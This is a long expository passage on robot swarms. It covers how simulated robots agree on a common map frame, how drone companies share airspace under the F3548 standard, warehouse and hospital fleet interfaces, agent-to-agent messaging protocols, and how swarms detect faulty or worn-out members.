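EMERGE also helped to fund a method with published measurements. *Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms* (Jones and Hauert, 2024) describes how simulated robots can agree on a common map frame, which is a zero point from which they all measure positions. If one robot reports a box three metres to the east, the others need its zero point to locate the box. The robots have no central computer to tell them where they are, and each one starts by treating its own position as the centre of the swarm.

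Every half second, each robot estimates its current position and links that estimate to the previous one using the distance its sensors indicate it has travelled. It keeps only the ten most recent estimates, which cover about five seconds of movement.

When a robot sees another within half a metre, it adds a link between its own position and the other's position at that moment. Ten times a second, each robot picks one robot in range, and the two exchange messages about the positions that their sightings connect. Both then adjust their estimates to fit the links better. The estimates and measurements form a network called a factor graph, and no robot stores all of it.

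Suppose robots P and Q each assume their own position is zero, but P sees Q 0.4 metres to its east, so they cannot both be right. If they are equally uncertain and the sighting is exact, P changes its estimate to 0.2 metres west of zero and Q changes its estimate to 0.2 metres east. They now agree on where zero is. As the robots move around and meet others, the agreement spreads to robots that have never met.

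### Combining two estimates

Robots are rarely equally uncertain, so their messages also have to include how reliable each estimate is. In Gaussian belief propagation, the method Jones and Hauert use, every message contains a best estimate and a variance, which is larger when the likely error is larger. The method assumes that errors follow a bell curve, also called a Gaussian distribution.

Suppose a robot's record of its own movements puts it 4.0 metres east of the common zero point, with a variance of 1. A neighbouring robot estimates its own position at 4.7 metres east, with a variance of 0.2, and measures the first robot as 0.3 metres further east, with a variance of 0.05. Together, the neighbour's two estimates place the first robot at 5.0 metres, with a variance of 0.25.

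The robot weights the two estimates by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Its own estimate has a precision of 1/1 = 1, and the neighbour's has 1/0.25 = 4. The combined precision is 5, so the new variance is 1/5 = 0.2. The new position is

(1 × 4.0 + 4 × 5.0)/5 = 4.8 metres.

The result is closer to the more reliable estimate, and its variance is lower than either of the original ones.

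This works only if the two estimates are independent. If the robot counted the neighbour's message twice, the precision would rise to 9 and the estimate would move to about 4.9 metres with a variance of 0.11. If it counted the message ten times, it would get 4.98 metres and a variance of 0.024. The robot would become much more certain without any new evidence, and if the neighbour was wrong, it would be confident of the wrong position.

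Double counting can easily happen when robots keep exchanging their latest estimates, because a robot's reply includes the information its neighbour sent. The method subtracts the neighbour's contribution from the reply. The combined estimate has a precision of 5 and a weighted total of 5 × 4.8 = 24. The neighbour supplied 4 of the precision and 4 × 5.0 = 20 of the total. The remaining precision of 1 and total of 4 give the robot's original estimate of 4.0 metres with a variance of 1, which is the only information new to the neighbour.

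Evidence can still return by a longer route, from P to Q to a third robot and back to P. The computer scientists Yair Weiss and William Freeman showed in 1999 that if the messages settle, the best estimates are still correct but the variances may be wrong. To help the messages settle, Jones and Hauert blend 20% new information with 80% of the previous message to form each new message.

### What the simulated robots achieved

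In a simulated arena of 25 square metres, the robots agreed on a common coordinate frame in less than a minute. Jones and Hauert counted them as agreeing when their zero points were, on average, less than 4 centimetres from the swarm's average zero point. Each robot needed only a few hundred calculations and a few hundred bytes of messages per second, which even a cheap processor can handle. Agreement took longer in larger arenas, and sending updates more than ten times a second brought little improvement. Messaging rose sharply when more robots shared the same space.

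A robot cannot observe whether all the others agree with it, so it has to estimate when to trust the map. It records how long it takes to meet half of the swarm and trusts the map once three times that long has passed since the start. In more than 95% of 2,886 simulations, the swarm had agreed by then. Jones and Hauert had started 4,200 simulations but excluded from this figure those in which the robots did not fit into the arena or failed to agree within 1,000 seconds. The rule also requires each robot to know how many robots are in the swarm.

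Once the robots had a common frame, simple rules could arrange 150 of them into circles and lines. A robot wandered at random until it was inside the desired shape, then slowed to a tenth of its speed and moved towards its neighbours. Each shape took about 40 seconds to form.

A second test was closer to warehouse work. Ten robots kept track of cargo carriers that moved from time to time, and shared their latest sightings when they met. In one version the robots wandered at random. In the other, once a robot had some information about every carrier, it headed for the one whose last sighting was oldest. With ten carriers moving slowly, the second method reduced the average error in the robots' estimates of the carriers' positions by 38% compared with wandering. The advantage shrank as the number of carriers grew, perhaps because the robots tended to travel together when spreading out would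 have been better. Nobody had programmed them to travel together; they did so because news from the robot in front made the next carrier along the most useful target for the robots behind it.

All these results come from simulation, although Jones and Hauert planned to use real robots later. The simulated robots had synchronised clocks and could identify one another by sight. In the equations, they also measured directions along the same axes, as if each had a perfect compass. Real robots with poor compasses would have to agree on which way is east as well as on where zero is. The robots also agree on the zero point among themselves, without reference to the building, so a robot still has to see door 3 before the swarm can put it on the map.

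The method fits Deroy and colleagues' proposal quite well. The robots hold the frame collectively, communicate only when they are close to each other, and exchange only what they need to work out positions. But they all run the same program and use the same message format, so the simulations do not test EMERGE's more ambitious claim that awareness can arise among machines without a common language.

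### When more information does not help

Better estimates do not always lead to better results for the group, even though the rule for combining estimates seems to favour sharing as much as possible, because every independent estimate reduces the variance. In *A Framework for the Examination of Awareness in Artificial Systems*, Lee, Meertens and colleagues (2025) tested whether better information improved a robot swarm's results in a warehouse task. They varied whether the robots knew a box's exact position or only which quarter of the area it was in, and whether they could diagnose a fault or only detect it.

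The swarm was not most efficient when it had the most information of both kinds. Meertens and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, conclude that it may sometimes be better for a system to be "just aware enough". They do not say how large the difference was or explain what caused it.

Crowding is one possible explanation. If ten robots learn the exact position of the same box, all ten may drive to it, and nine will have wasted the trip. Robots that know only which quarter to search will spread out and may find other boxes on the way. If crowding was the cause, the problem was how the robots used the exact positions, and the swarm could keep them but use an auction to send one robot to each box. Diagnosis may also take time that the robots could have spent carrying boxes, though a mechanic might prefer a slightly slower swarm that can report which part has broken.

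*When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and colleagues, 2021) gives clearer evidence against unlimited sharing. Its robots had to agree on the best option in an environment that could change, and the swarm adapted better when each robot had a shorter communication range. The researchers used mathematical models, simulations and real Kilobots, the small vibrating robots from the earlier voting experiments. The University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* gives the example of flying robots that monitor a forest fire. If the fire changes direction, the few robots that detect the change have to get all the others to change their decision.

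According to *Less is more*, an article in the student newspaper Forge Press, the study builds on the voter model, in which robots copy one another's opinions. Suppose 50 robots agree on a site and one of them discovers a better one. If it can hear all the others, every message it receives favours the old site, so it gives up its discovery at the first update. If its communication range is short, it may have nobody nearby at two updates out of three, in which case it keeps its discovery until the third update, on average. In the meantime, it can tell the robots it meets, and others may discover the new site for themselves.

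This example shows only why a discovery may last longer. A short range also means that fewer robots hear about the discovery at once, so designers still have to test which effect is larger. Too little communication also causes problems. A forest-fire swarm whose members never met would not adapt at all, and Kelly (2025) points out in *Self-organised communication-aware control structures for robot swarms* that swarms rely on messages between neighbours for tasks such as exploration and mapping.

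Talamali's result is consistent with Jones and Hauert's because the messages have different contents. A new sighting of a robot is evidence about its position, but a message in favour of the old site may contain no new observation, since the sender may have copied its opinion from another robot. If 49 robots copied one early reading, they have one piece of evidence between them. A robot that lets their number outweigh its own fresh reading makes a mistake much like double counting.

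The age of the information matters too. Suppose one sighting of a box has a typical error of 2 centimetres but is ten minutes old, while another has a typical error of 20 centimetres and is five seconds old. The variances are 0.0004 and 0.04 square metres, so the rule for combining estimates would give the old sighting 100 times the weight. If somebody has moved the box since the old sighting, the robot will drive to the wrong place. Jones and Hauert's robots therefore keep the newest sighting of a carrier even if an older one was more precise. A designer could instead increase a sighting's variance as it ages, but would then need some idea of how often boxes move.

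Robots also have to share communication capacity. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) describes how changes in a swarm's density can suddenly alter its connections, the competition to send messages and the freshness of the information. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) found that a longer communication range helped when robots used a local broadcast, but increased conflicts among more than 60 robots when they used a method that tracked message versions. A range that works well for 20 warehouse robots may therefore be wrong for 100.

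### Is "awareness" only a new name for state estimation?

Jones and Hauert's robots perform what engineers already call state estimation, which means calculating quantities such as position from imperfect measurements. Jones and Hauert note that Gaussian belief propagation is not new and that factor graphs are central to many estimation problems in robotics. Critics can therefore object that "shared awareness" only relabels familiar methods and makes them sound closer to a mind than they are.

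*Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a drone that maps its surroundings is already aware under a broad dictionary definition. The paper introduces eight projects, including EMERGE, that the EU funded under a programme called Awareness Inside. The projects do not agree on what "awareness" means. EMERGE's researchers separate it from consciousness, while the researchers of ASTOUND, a chatbot project, mostly use "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" interchangeably. An operator who hears that a swarm is "aware" could easily expect too much of it.

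Meertens and colleagues prefer the word "awareness" partly to avoid claims about consciousness. They argue that awareness comes in degrees, and aviation researchers already speak of a crew's situation awareness without suggesting that the crew has a collective experience. They also don't count every system that processes information towards a goal as aware. A thermostat responds to temperature, but it cannot adapt its response or combine the temperature with other information. Awareness in their sense requires an ability that works reliably, and not by coincidence, across a range of suitable conditions.

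By that standard, a warehouse robot that knows its position but reaches door 3 only when the aisles are empty has little spatial awareness. To test it properly, engineers would have to move the obstacles, change the lighting and repeat the trip many times. They could test a whole swarm similarly and compare its abilities with those of a very different system. Meertens and colleagues accept that this approach resembles behaviourism, which explains minds through observable behaviour. They call it a choice of method, made because different machines may achieve the same ability in different ways.

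Their reply does distinguish state estimation, which is a calculation, from awareness, which in their sense is an ability to use the result under varied conditions. But engineers already test reliability and robustness without calling them awareness. The new term would be more useful if a system's scores on the five dimensions predicted how well it would do a job it had not yet tried. *Can awareness be fairly evaluated across artificial systems?* (2026), a conference abstract on the same method, lists the prediction of task performance as a requirement. But the profiles Meertens and colleagues have published so far, for a delivery swarm, a farm robot's gripper and a program that classifies medical images, are hypothetical. The warehouse study by Lee and colleagues did measure performance, but engineers could describe its result just as well by saying that the robots had either rough or exact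 positions.

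## How can systems from different makers share the same space?

Jones and Hauert's simulated robots could build a common map because they all ran the same program. Robots A and B in the warehouse run different programs, so their makers, or the company that bought them, have to agree on several things first. Each robot needs an identity that the other recognises, and both must state positions and times in the same way. They have to exchange intended paths, because two robots ten metres apart may be about to meet or turn away from each other. If the paths cross, a priority rule has to determine which gives way. Some person or program also needs the authority to decide when the rule doesn't cover the situation or a maker disputes it.

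Competing drone companies have agreed on most of these points in parts of the United States, so drone traffic is a fairly detailed example of what such an agreement involves.

### One drone flight, from plan to replanning

The companies use F3548, the *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM. It describes how "service suppliers", the systems that manage flight plans for drone operators, exchange those plans. Suppose company A wants to send out a parcel at 10:00, and company B already has a plan that crosses A's route.

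A's supplier describes the flight as a chain of boxes in the air, each with a start and an end time. It then checks a shared directory to find which other suppliers have flights nearby. The directory holds only the approximate location of each flight and the contact details of its supplier, so A's supplier has to get the full plan from B's supplier.

Two plans conflict if a box from one and a box from the other share at least one point in space and overlap in time. A's drone would cross Main Street between 10:07 and 10:09, and B's between 10:08 and 10:10, so these plans conflict. The regulator decides which flights have higher priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. If they may not, the flight planned first keeps its route. A's supplier could delay its flight by four minutes or send it higher. ASTM deliberately didn't specify how to find a new route, so that companies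 can develop their own methods. If no route is free, the drone stays on the ground.

Every plan has a version number that changes whenever its supplier edits the plan. The directory uses these numbers to confirm that A's supplier compared its plan with the latest version of every plan nearby. If a nearby plan changed during the check, A's supplier has to start again. When the check succeeds, A's plan becomes "Accepted", then "Activated" for the flight and "Ended" afterwards.

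Suppose a headwind slows A's drone, and it is still over Main Street at 10:14. The flight becomes "Nonconforming", and A's supplier adds boxes that show where the drone might go and notifies suppliers with flights nearby. Those suppliers can then request the drone's live position, which they cannot do during a normal flight. If A's supplier finds a new plan without conflicts, the flight returns to "Activated". If the drone stays outside its plan for too long, the flight becomes "Contingent" and cannot return to normal, so other companies have to plan around it.

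All of this depends on suppliers implementing the steps the same way. InterUSS, an open-source project, provides automated tests to check whether they do. One test tries to create a flight that is "Nonconforming" from the start, and the directory should reject it.

### Collisions that the check cannot prevent

ASTM estimates that checking plans in advance makes collisions between participating drones roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how many drones take part and how often they deviate from their plans.

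A drone must be inside its boxes for at least 95% of its flight time, so on a 20-minute flight it may spend a minute outside them. The standard does not limit how far it may stray in that minute, and two plans one centimetre apart do not count as conflicting. Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2024) therefore propose two more requirements in *A Method of Compliance for Achieving Target Collision Risk in UTM Operations*. Suppliers would have to base plans on a known pattern of how far drones stray, and keep plans far enough apart to meet a target for collision risk.

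Even with wider gaps, drones need other protection. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes two further layers, one that separates drones during flight when a conflict is developing and an onboard system that avoids a collision at the last moment. F3548 covers neither, and following it would not have routed Amazon's two drones around the crane in Arizona unless an authorised body had entered the crane as an obstacle. But if a drone's position reports stop for long enough, a supplier that monitors them treats the drone as having departed from its plan. An alert about this could have drawn attention to the loss of the first drone before the second took off.

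Aircraft with pilots on board mostly remain outside the system. Many broadcast their position using a signal called ADS-B, which drones can receive, but some gliders, crop dusters and helicopters do not have to. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that drones generally may not broadcast on ADS-B themselves, partly because so many drones could overload its frequencies. A helicopter pilot therefore cannot use it to find a drone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, wants a two-way system but had not set technical milestones for one.

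### Shared airspace around Dallas

The first American flights to share airspace in this way took place in June 2024, according to Wing, one of the drone companies involved. In July the FAA (2024) authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver packages in the same airspace near Dallas. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP* reports that the programme began with five companies and had more than 12 within a year. Each service supplier signs a data-sharing agreement and has a representative on the committees that oversee the system, according to a paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The FAA and NASA attend as observers. The companies therefore agree on common rules in committee and use the priority rule to resolve conflicts between individual flights.

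The most detailed traffic figures come from Flytrex, a delivery company that has shared airspace with Wing since 2025. McNabb (2026) reports in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* that the two companies made about 8,000 flights in two overlapping areas in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and Flytrex recorded no conflicts. In one area, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

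A "conflict" in F3548 is an overlap between plans, so zero conflicts may mean only that the check worked as designed. The count does not measure how close the drones came to one another, or how many flights the companies had to delay or reroute. Even if there were no collisions, 8,000 flights are too few to establish a very low risk, because a collision rate of one in 2,700 flights would still leave about a 5% chance of seeing none. Flytrex also has an interest in the system's success, and its product manager co-chairs the programme's technical committee. The figures do show that two competitors can run this system every day without staff coordinating individual flights.

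Traffic was also light compared with what the system may eventually have to handle. The 8,000 flights average about 260 a day, or one every 2.3 minutes if each day's flights took place within ten hours. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated a much busier moment, in which an authority closes some airspace and two suppliers have to replan 40 flights at once. At the same time, a drone already in the air has left its plan and has 60 seconds to get a new one.

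Each time one supplier finishes a check, the set of accepted plans changes and the other supplier may have to start again. This is a race condition, like the one behind the AWS outage, although here the version numbers prevent an outdated plan from being accepted. The repeated checks cause delays. When all 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds, or half the time available to the drone in the air. The drone would also need time to calculate a route and receive it. Jessen suggests giving urgent requests priority or making suppliers take turns. The simulation used a simple conflict check and one scenario, so a real network may slow down at a different point.

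In the simulation, the supplier with the faster connection also had an advantage. One flight was always rejected when both suppliers had equally good connections, but its chances of approval improved as the rival supplier's connection got slower. A company could therefore gain access to airspace by moving its computers closer to the directory. F3548 has no fairness requirements, although the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* says the American framework "assures equitable access to shared airspace". The standard does require suppliers to keep records that could help regulators write fairness rules later.

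### Ground robots with one controller or several

A warehouse owner can avoid negotiations between makers by putting all the robots under one controller. VDA 5050, an interface developed by German car-industry and machinery associations, defines the messages between the controller and the robots. The controller sends each robot a route of points and the stretches between them, releasing the first part and marking the rest as provisional. The robot must stop at the end of the released part unless the controller has extended it. Along the way, it reports its position, battery level and faults.

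In the warehouse, the controller could reserve aisles this way, so the makers' different passing rules would no longer matter. VDA 5050 specifies the messages but not how the controller should plan traffic, so a poor controller can still send too many robots to one door. The interface was also designed for vehicles that follow given routes. Later versions let a vehicle leave its line within a set corridor to get around an obstacle, but a robot that normally plans its own path still gives up much of that freedom.

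Makers have demonstrated mixed fleets under one controller at events such as the "AGV Mesh-Up" in Dortmund. A prepared demonstration is easier than a factory shift, where people also drive forklifts that the controller does not direct.

Open-RMF, an open-source system, lets each fleet keep its own controller. A program called a fleet adapter connects each controller to a shared schedule and posts the robots' intended routes there. If two routes conflict, each adapter proposes ways to accommodate the other, and a separate program chooses among the proposals. Suppose the A robot would lose 12 seconds by waiting and the B robot would lose 8. A program that minimises total delay would make B wait. Under the drone rule, B would keep its route if it had planned first, even if waiting would delay it only slightly.

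This method can reduce delays, but it relies on each maker's estimates. If maker B's adapter estimated 8 seconds for a detour that took 15, A would have to wait. The warehouse's owner could check the estimates against recorded trips, but a maker whose robots share a public building with a competitor's may be unwilling to hand over its records.

Open-RMF grew out of a Singapore programme for hospital robots, and Changi General Hospital was one of its test sites. Coordination is hard in hospitals because robots from several makers need the same lifts and corridors. Open-RMF can connect to lifts and doors, so a robot does not have to wait for a person to open them. But each kind of robot needs a suitable adapter. Some makers also let outside software see their robots' positions but not control the robots, so other fleets have to work around them. Open-RMF's developers allow at most one such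 fleet in a shared space, because if two met, the system could not tell either to give way. Open-RMF also receives no planned routes from patients, visitors or staff pushing beds.

### What message protocols settle for software agents

Software agents can conflict by booking the same loading door or changing the same file. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different developers exchange tasks. Each agent publishes its skills, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task, check whether the work is in progress, answer its questions and collect the result. Neither agent has to reveal its internal memory or tools.

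The protocol thus specifies how agents find each other and exchange work. It does not guarantee that an agent is as good as its description, or that both agents interpret a request the same way. Suppose the warehouse's purchasing agent orders boxes from two suppliers' agents "for Friday". One schedules its boxes to leave on Friday, and the other schedules them to arrive on Friday. Both report the task as completed, but half the boxes arrive late.

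Agent2Agent also has no equivalent of the drone directory. If both suppliers' agents plan a delivery to door 3 at 9:00, the protocol neither requires them to compare plans nor determines which lorry goes first. Developers can build a booking system on top of the protocol, but the companies must then agree on priorities and on who settles disputes.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by how much common governance language-model agents have. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations work under agreed rules, each can stop only its own agents, and their incentives may conflict. On the open internet there may be no common authority, and an agent may deal with others whose owners are unknown.

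The warehouse company is in the first situation if it controls both fleets. The Dallas drone companies resemble the second, although Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to language-model agents. If B's agent keeps cancelling bookings made by A's agent, company A can withdraw its agent or complain, but it cannot inspect or correct B's instructions. Reid and colleagues warn that no single organisation may be able to prevent such failures, so preventing them takes shared rules, public infrastructure or collective action. They also worry that human supervisors may be overwhelmed before they can intervene, as Waymo's remote workers were in the San Francisco power cut. Their report, which draws on existing research and consultations with practitioners, helps a company work out who could act on a risk, but not how likely the risk is.

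### Why companies withhold data, and the case for compulsion

A drone company's flight plans can reveal where its customers live and how fast its business is growing, and its records of near misses can help someone who sues it. Companies also have less reason to share data if incompatibility protects their sales, since a warehouse that owns ten robots from one maker may buy ten more from the same maker to avoid mixing makes. After an accident, companies may think it safest to say nothing. Neither maker of the Navy drone boats that collided would comment on the collision.

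The Dallas companies dealt with part of this problem by limiting what they share. Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace World* reports that they agreed on how to classify and share data, and on principles for service levels that left room for competition. F3548 helps because the central directory never receives full plans, and a rival can request live positions only when a drone has left its plan. The companies also had a strong reason to cooperate, because the FAA's permission to fly in the same area depended on keeping their drones apart.

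Voluntary agreements become much less effective if some drones stay out. The check covers a meeting between two drones only if both take part. If a share p of drones takes part and drones meet at random, the check covers p² of meetings, which is 81% at 90% participation. Suppose it prevents 999 out of 1,000 collisions in the meetings it covers. The other 19% of meetings keep their full risk, so total collisions fall only about fivefold. At 99% participation, they fall about 48-fold. Each company that stays out also endangers the drones of companies that joined, which is the strongest reason to make participation compulsory.

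The FAA proposed a partial requirement in August 2025. According to the consultancy TTP, operators that fly drones beyond their sight would need to check plans and monitor flights in controlled airspace and over more densely populated areas. A related proposal would certify the companies that provide these services. Butterworth-Hayes, in *The FAA's BVLOS NPRM*, quotes strong supporters in the drone industry, including Wing and the service supplier ANRA, which both stand to gain business. Air traffic managers were more concerned, partly because talking to the new services could add to controllers' work. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final rule was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

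The proposal would also burden people who never joined the drone companies' agreement. In some places, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, even though their pilots may not see a small drone in time. A mandatory standard could make weaknesses harder to fix, such as the advantage that fast connections give and the delays in Jessen's simulation. Regulators can reduce that risk by requiring companies to share plans and meet a safety target while leaving the technical method open to revision.

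The argument for legally requiring a common interface is weaker inside a warehouse, because the owner can refuse to buy robots that do not support one. No buyer has that power in public airspace. A government could fairly easily require software agents to use a common message format, but the two suppliers' agents would still interpret "for Friday" differently.

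## What happens when some members break down or mislead the rest?

Agreed rules and message formats help only while the machines using them work properly and report truthfully. Researchers often argue that breakdowns matter little to a swarm because it has many members and no central planner to lose. Winfield and Nembrini (2006) objected in *Safety in Numbers* that few of these researchers had backed this claim with experiments or theory.

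For some jobs, adding robots makes the group less likely to fail. Suppose each robot has a 10% chance of breaking down completely during a shift, and any one robot could finish the work alone. If failures are independent, two robots both fail in 1% of shifts, and ten robots all fail in one shift out of ten billion.

If one faulty robot can disrupt the others, a larger swarm is more likely to be disrupted. A partial failure leaves a robot running but behaving wrongly. If each robot has an independent 1% chance of a partial failure, the chance that at least one of n robots has one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 9.6% for 10 robots, 18% for the warehouse's 20 and 63% for 100. How much this matters depends on how much harm one such robot can do.

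### One robot that holds back the rest

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the harm with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled laboratory robots. The robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and any robot that drifted away turned back towards the group. Together, these rules moved the swarm towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. At least five robots had to take part for this to work.

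The researchers then made some robots fail. A robot that loses all power becomes an obstacle, and the others go around it. A robot does more harm if its motors fail but its infrared signals continue, because its neighbours still treat it as part of the group and keep turning back towards it. The table gives the average time the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind, over ten runs of each kind.

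| Failure | Time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot loses all power | 387 seconds |
| Two robots lose all power | 453 seconds |
| One robot's motors fail but its signals continue | 879 seconds |
| Two robots' motors fail but their signals continue | 1,279 seconds, counting only the six runs in which the swarm reached the beacon |

With two partial failures, the swarm succeeded in six runs and broke down completely in the other four. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

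A warehouse robot with dead motors but a working radio could cause similar trouble by winning auctions for boxes it cannot carry. Switching off its radio would at least let the other robots take those boxes.

### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield used these measurements to estimate how reliability changes with size. They treated the swarm as a "k-out-of-N" system, which works as long as at least k of its N robots do. If r is the probability that one robot is still working at time t, the swarm's reliability is

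R = Σ C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)^(N − i), added up from i = k to i = N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. They calculated r as e^(−t/M), where M is the average time before a robot fails. For M they used eight hours, a figure from a study that tracked 13 robots from three makers for two years. With ten robots, of which five must work, reliability starts to fall quickly after about 100 minutes.

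That calculation leaves out how a failed robot holds back the others. To include this, the researchers assumed that a swarm can escape if no more than 10% of its robots have failed, because a swarm of ten always escaped one partially failed robot but not always two. They then calculated the chance that failures would stay within that limit until the swarm escaped.

Larger swarms take longer to escape. A swarm of N robots has a diameter proportional to √N and a speed proportional to 1/√N, so the time it takes to travel half its diameter is proportional to N. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, or about 88 seconds per robot.

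| Robots | Minutes to escape | Chance that a given robot fails in that time | Failures allowed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 3% | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 | 6% | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 | 11% | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 | 26% | 10 | under 0.1% |

The whole decline comes from the longer escape time. If 100 robots could get clear in 15 minutes, as ten did, their reliability would be above 99.9%. Raising the robots' average time before failure from 8 to 24 hours also helps, increasing the maximum swarm size at 90% reliability from about 20 robots to 70.

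The model is pessimistic in treating every failure as the worst kind. It also assumes that failures are independent, that the swarm stays round and that the 10% limit, which comes from swarms of ten, holds for much larger ones. The exact figure for 40 robots is therefore uncertain. The underlying problem should affect any swarm in which failures accumulate faster than the group can recover. It matters less when each robot can work alone, for example when robots carry separate boxes along wide aisles.

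Some swarms cope better. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, real robots that choose temporary leaders reorganised and continued a mission without replacements after some had failed permanently. In simulation, they could do this even when the leader was among the failed robots. But the robots in these tests failed by shutting down, which is easier to handle than a robot that stops moving but still influences the others.

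### How robots detect faults in one another

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that swarms need something like an immune system, so that healthy robots can detect faulty ones and respond. In one simple method, every robot regularly signals that it is working, and its neighbours treat silence as a fault. Researchers have demonstrated this on real robots, but only for complete failures. A robot whose motors have failed would pass the test if it kept signalling. A robot can also check itself, unless the fault has disabled its power supply or computer.

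In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) simulated robots that judge one another's behaviour. Each robot answers six yes-or-no questions about every neighbour it can sense, such as whether the neighbour is moving and whether it turns when no other robot is close. The answers form one of 64 possible patterns. Robots compare answers with their neighbours and keep the majority's version. A model of how immune cells learn to tolerate the body's own tissue then classifies common patterns as normal and rare ones as abnormal. Each robot collects these classifications for nine seconds before it votes. It takes more than five votes to settle whether the swarm treats a robot as faulty.

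The researchers tested a swarm of 20 robots, one of them faulty, on five tasks with seven types of fault. In four simple tasks, such as flocking, the swarm detected motor faults and two kinds of obstacle-sensor fault for 89% of the time on average. It did worse with obstacle sensors that always reported a clear path (55%) and with faults in the sensors that locate other robots (32%). In a more complicated task, collecting items and bringing them back, it detected six of the faults 84% of the time. It detected the seventh, in the sensors that locate other robots, only 1% of the time.

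Many of the missed faults had little effect at the time, because the robot was not using the broken sensor or its neighbours moved out of its way. Such a fault could still become dangerous when the robot starts a job that depends on that sensor.

The swarm classified healthy robots correctly 97% to 99% of the time, but even a 2% error rate can make most alarms false if faults are rare. Suppose one of the warehouse's 20 robots is faulty for a tenth of the day, and the swarm detects it for 84% of that time. On average over the day, 0.084 robots are correctly flagged at any moment, while about 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 healthy robots are wrongly flagged. If the operators checked at random moments, about five in six of the flagged robots would be healthy. Designers can make the robots collect evidence for longer before voting, which reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults.

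A robot can also compare a neighbour with a simulation rather than the majority. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) developed a method for robots to predict what a healthy neighbour would do, using internal models. If the model predicts a left turn and the neighbour stands still, the difference suggests a fault. This could reveal a problem that affects most of the swarm, which a comparison with the majority would miss. As with Kaminka and Tambe's monitoring of teammates' plans, maker A would need information from maker B, but here B would also have to update it whenever B's program changed.

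There is less evidence from physical robots. By 2017, researchers had tested the simulation method on a single real robot but not on a swarm. Tarapore and his co-authors ran their 2017 experiments in simulation, partly because buying many e-puck robots is expensive. In 2019, they published work on detecting faults in physical swarms.

### Detecting wear

The faults Tarapore simulated were sudden, but robots often fail gradually as dust and dirt build up on their motors and sensors. Gradual failure is harder to detect because there is no clear moment when a robot becomes faulty, and its neighbours are deteriorating too.

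O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms with an Artificial Antibody Population Model*, developed a method for this problem. Each simulated robot stores five-second records of its speed, turning and power use, which O'Keeffe calls "antibodies". Every record has a score, and a score above 1 indicates a fault. In simplified form, the score changes at each update by

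s(1 + a·f) − b·n − c,

where s is how closely the record matches the robot's own recent behaviour, f is how closely it matches a known fault, n is its total match with the other robots' behaviour, and a, b and c are constants.

Suppose a = 1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3, and a robot keeps moving with a slow left wheel, so s = 1. Its nine neighbours match the record only slightly, at 0.1 each, so n = 0.9. The score rises by 1 − 0.18 − 0.3 = 0.52 per update and passes 1 after two updates. If the robots already have a similar fault in memory, with f = 0.5, the score rises by 1.02 per update and passes 1 after one. But if six of the neighbours have the same slow wheel, n might be 5.1, so the score falls by 0.32 per update and the swarm treats the slow wheel as normal.

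In tests with ten robots, one of which wore out, the method detected worn motors 64–78% of the time they were faulty. With a memory of earlier faults, this rose to 79–86%. For worn sensors, two rounds of learning raised the rate from 79–85% to 93–100%, but this version also produced many brief false alarms. False alarms about motors also increased when six or more of the ten robots wore out together.

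The memory also helps with diagnosis. When a new fault matches a known one, the robot can report the same cause. Excluding false alarms, O'Keeffe's robots correctly identified whether the left motor, the right motor or both had worn in 87% of cases. A mechanic could then bring the right part. All these tests were simulated, though earlier work on diagnosis by O'Keeffe and Alan Millard found that trends from simulation tended to recur on real robots.

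### Repairing robots before they fail

If a swarm detects wear early enough, the affected robot can still drive back for maintenance. O'Keeffe and Millard (2023), in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, tested this with five simulated robots digging a tunnel. Over ten runs of 15 minutes, nine robots in total ran out of power when wear went untreated. None did when robots monitored themselves and returned for maintenance, but this swarm used almost twice as much power as one without wear.

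*Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) compared early repair with shutting faulty robots down, using simulations of 5, 10 or 20 robots that fetched items across an open arena or through three corridors. A faulty robot either returned to base for repair or shut down where it was, and a new robot replaced each one that shut down. The abandoned robots became obstacles. Other robots took longer to get around them and so were more likely to fail nearby, which made the obstacles larger. In the corridors, abandoned robots could stop the work entirely.

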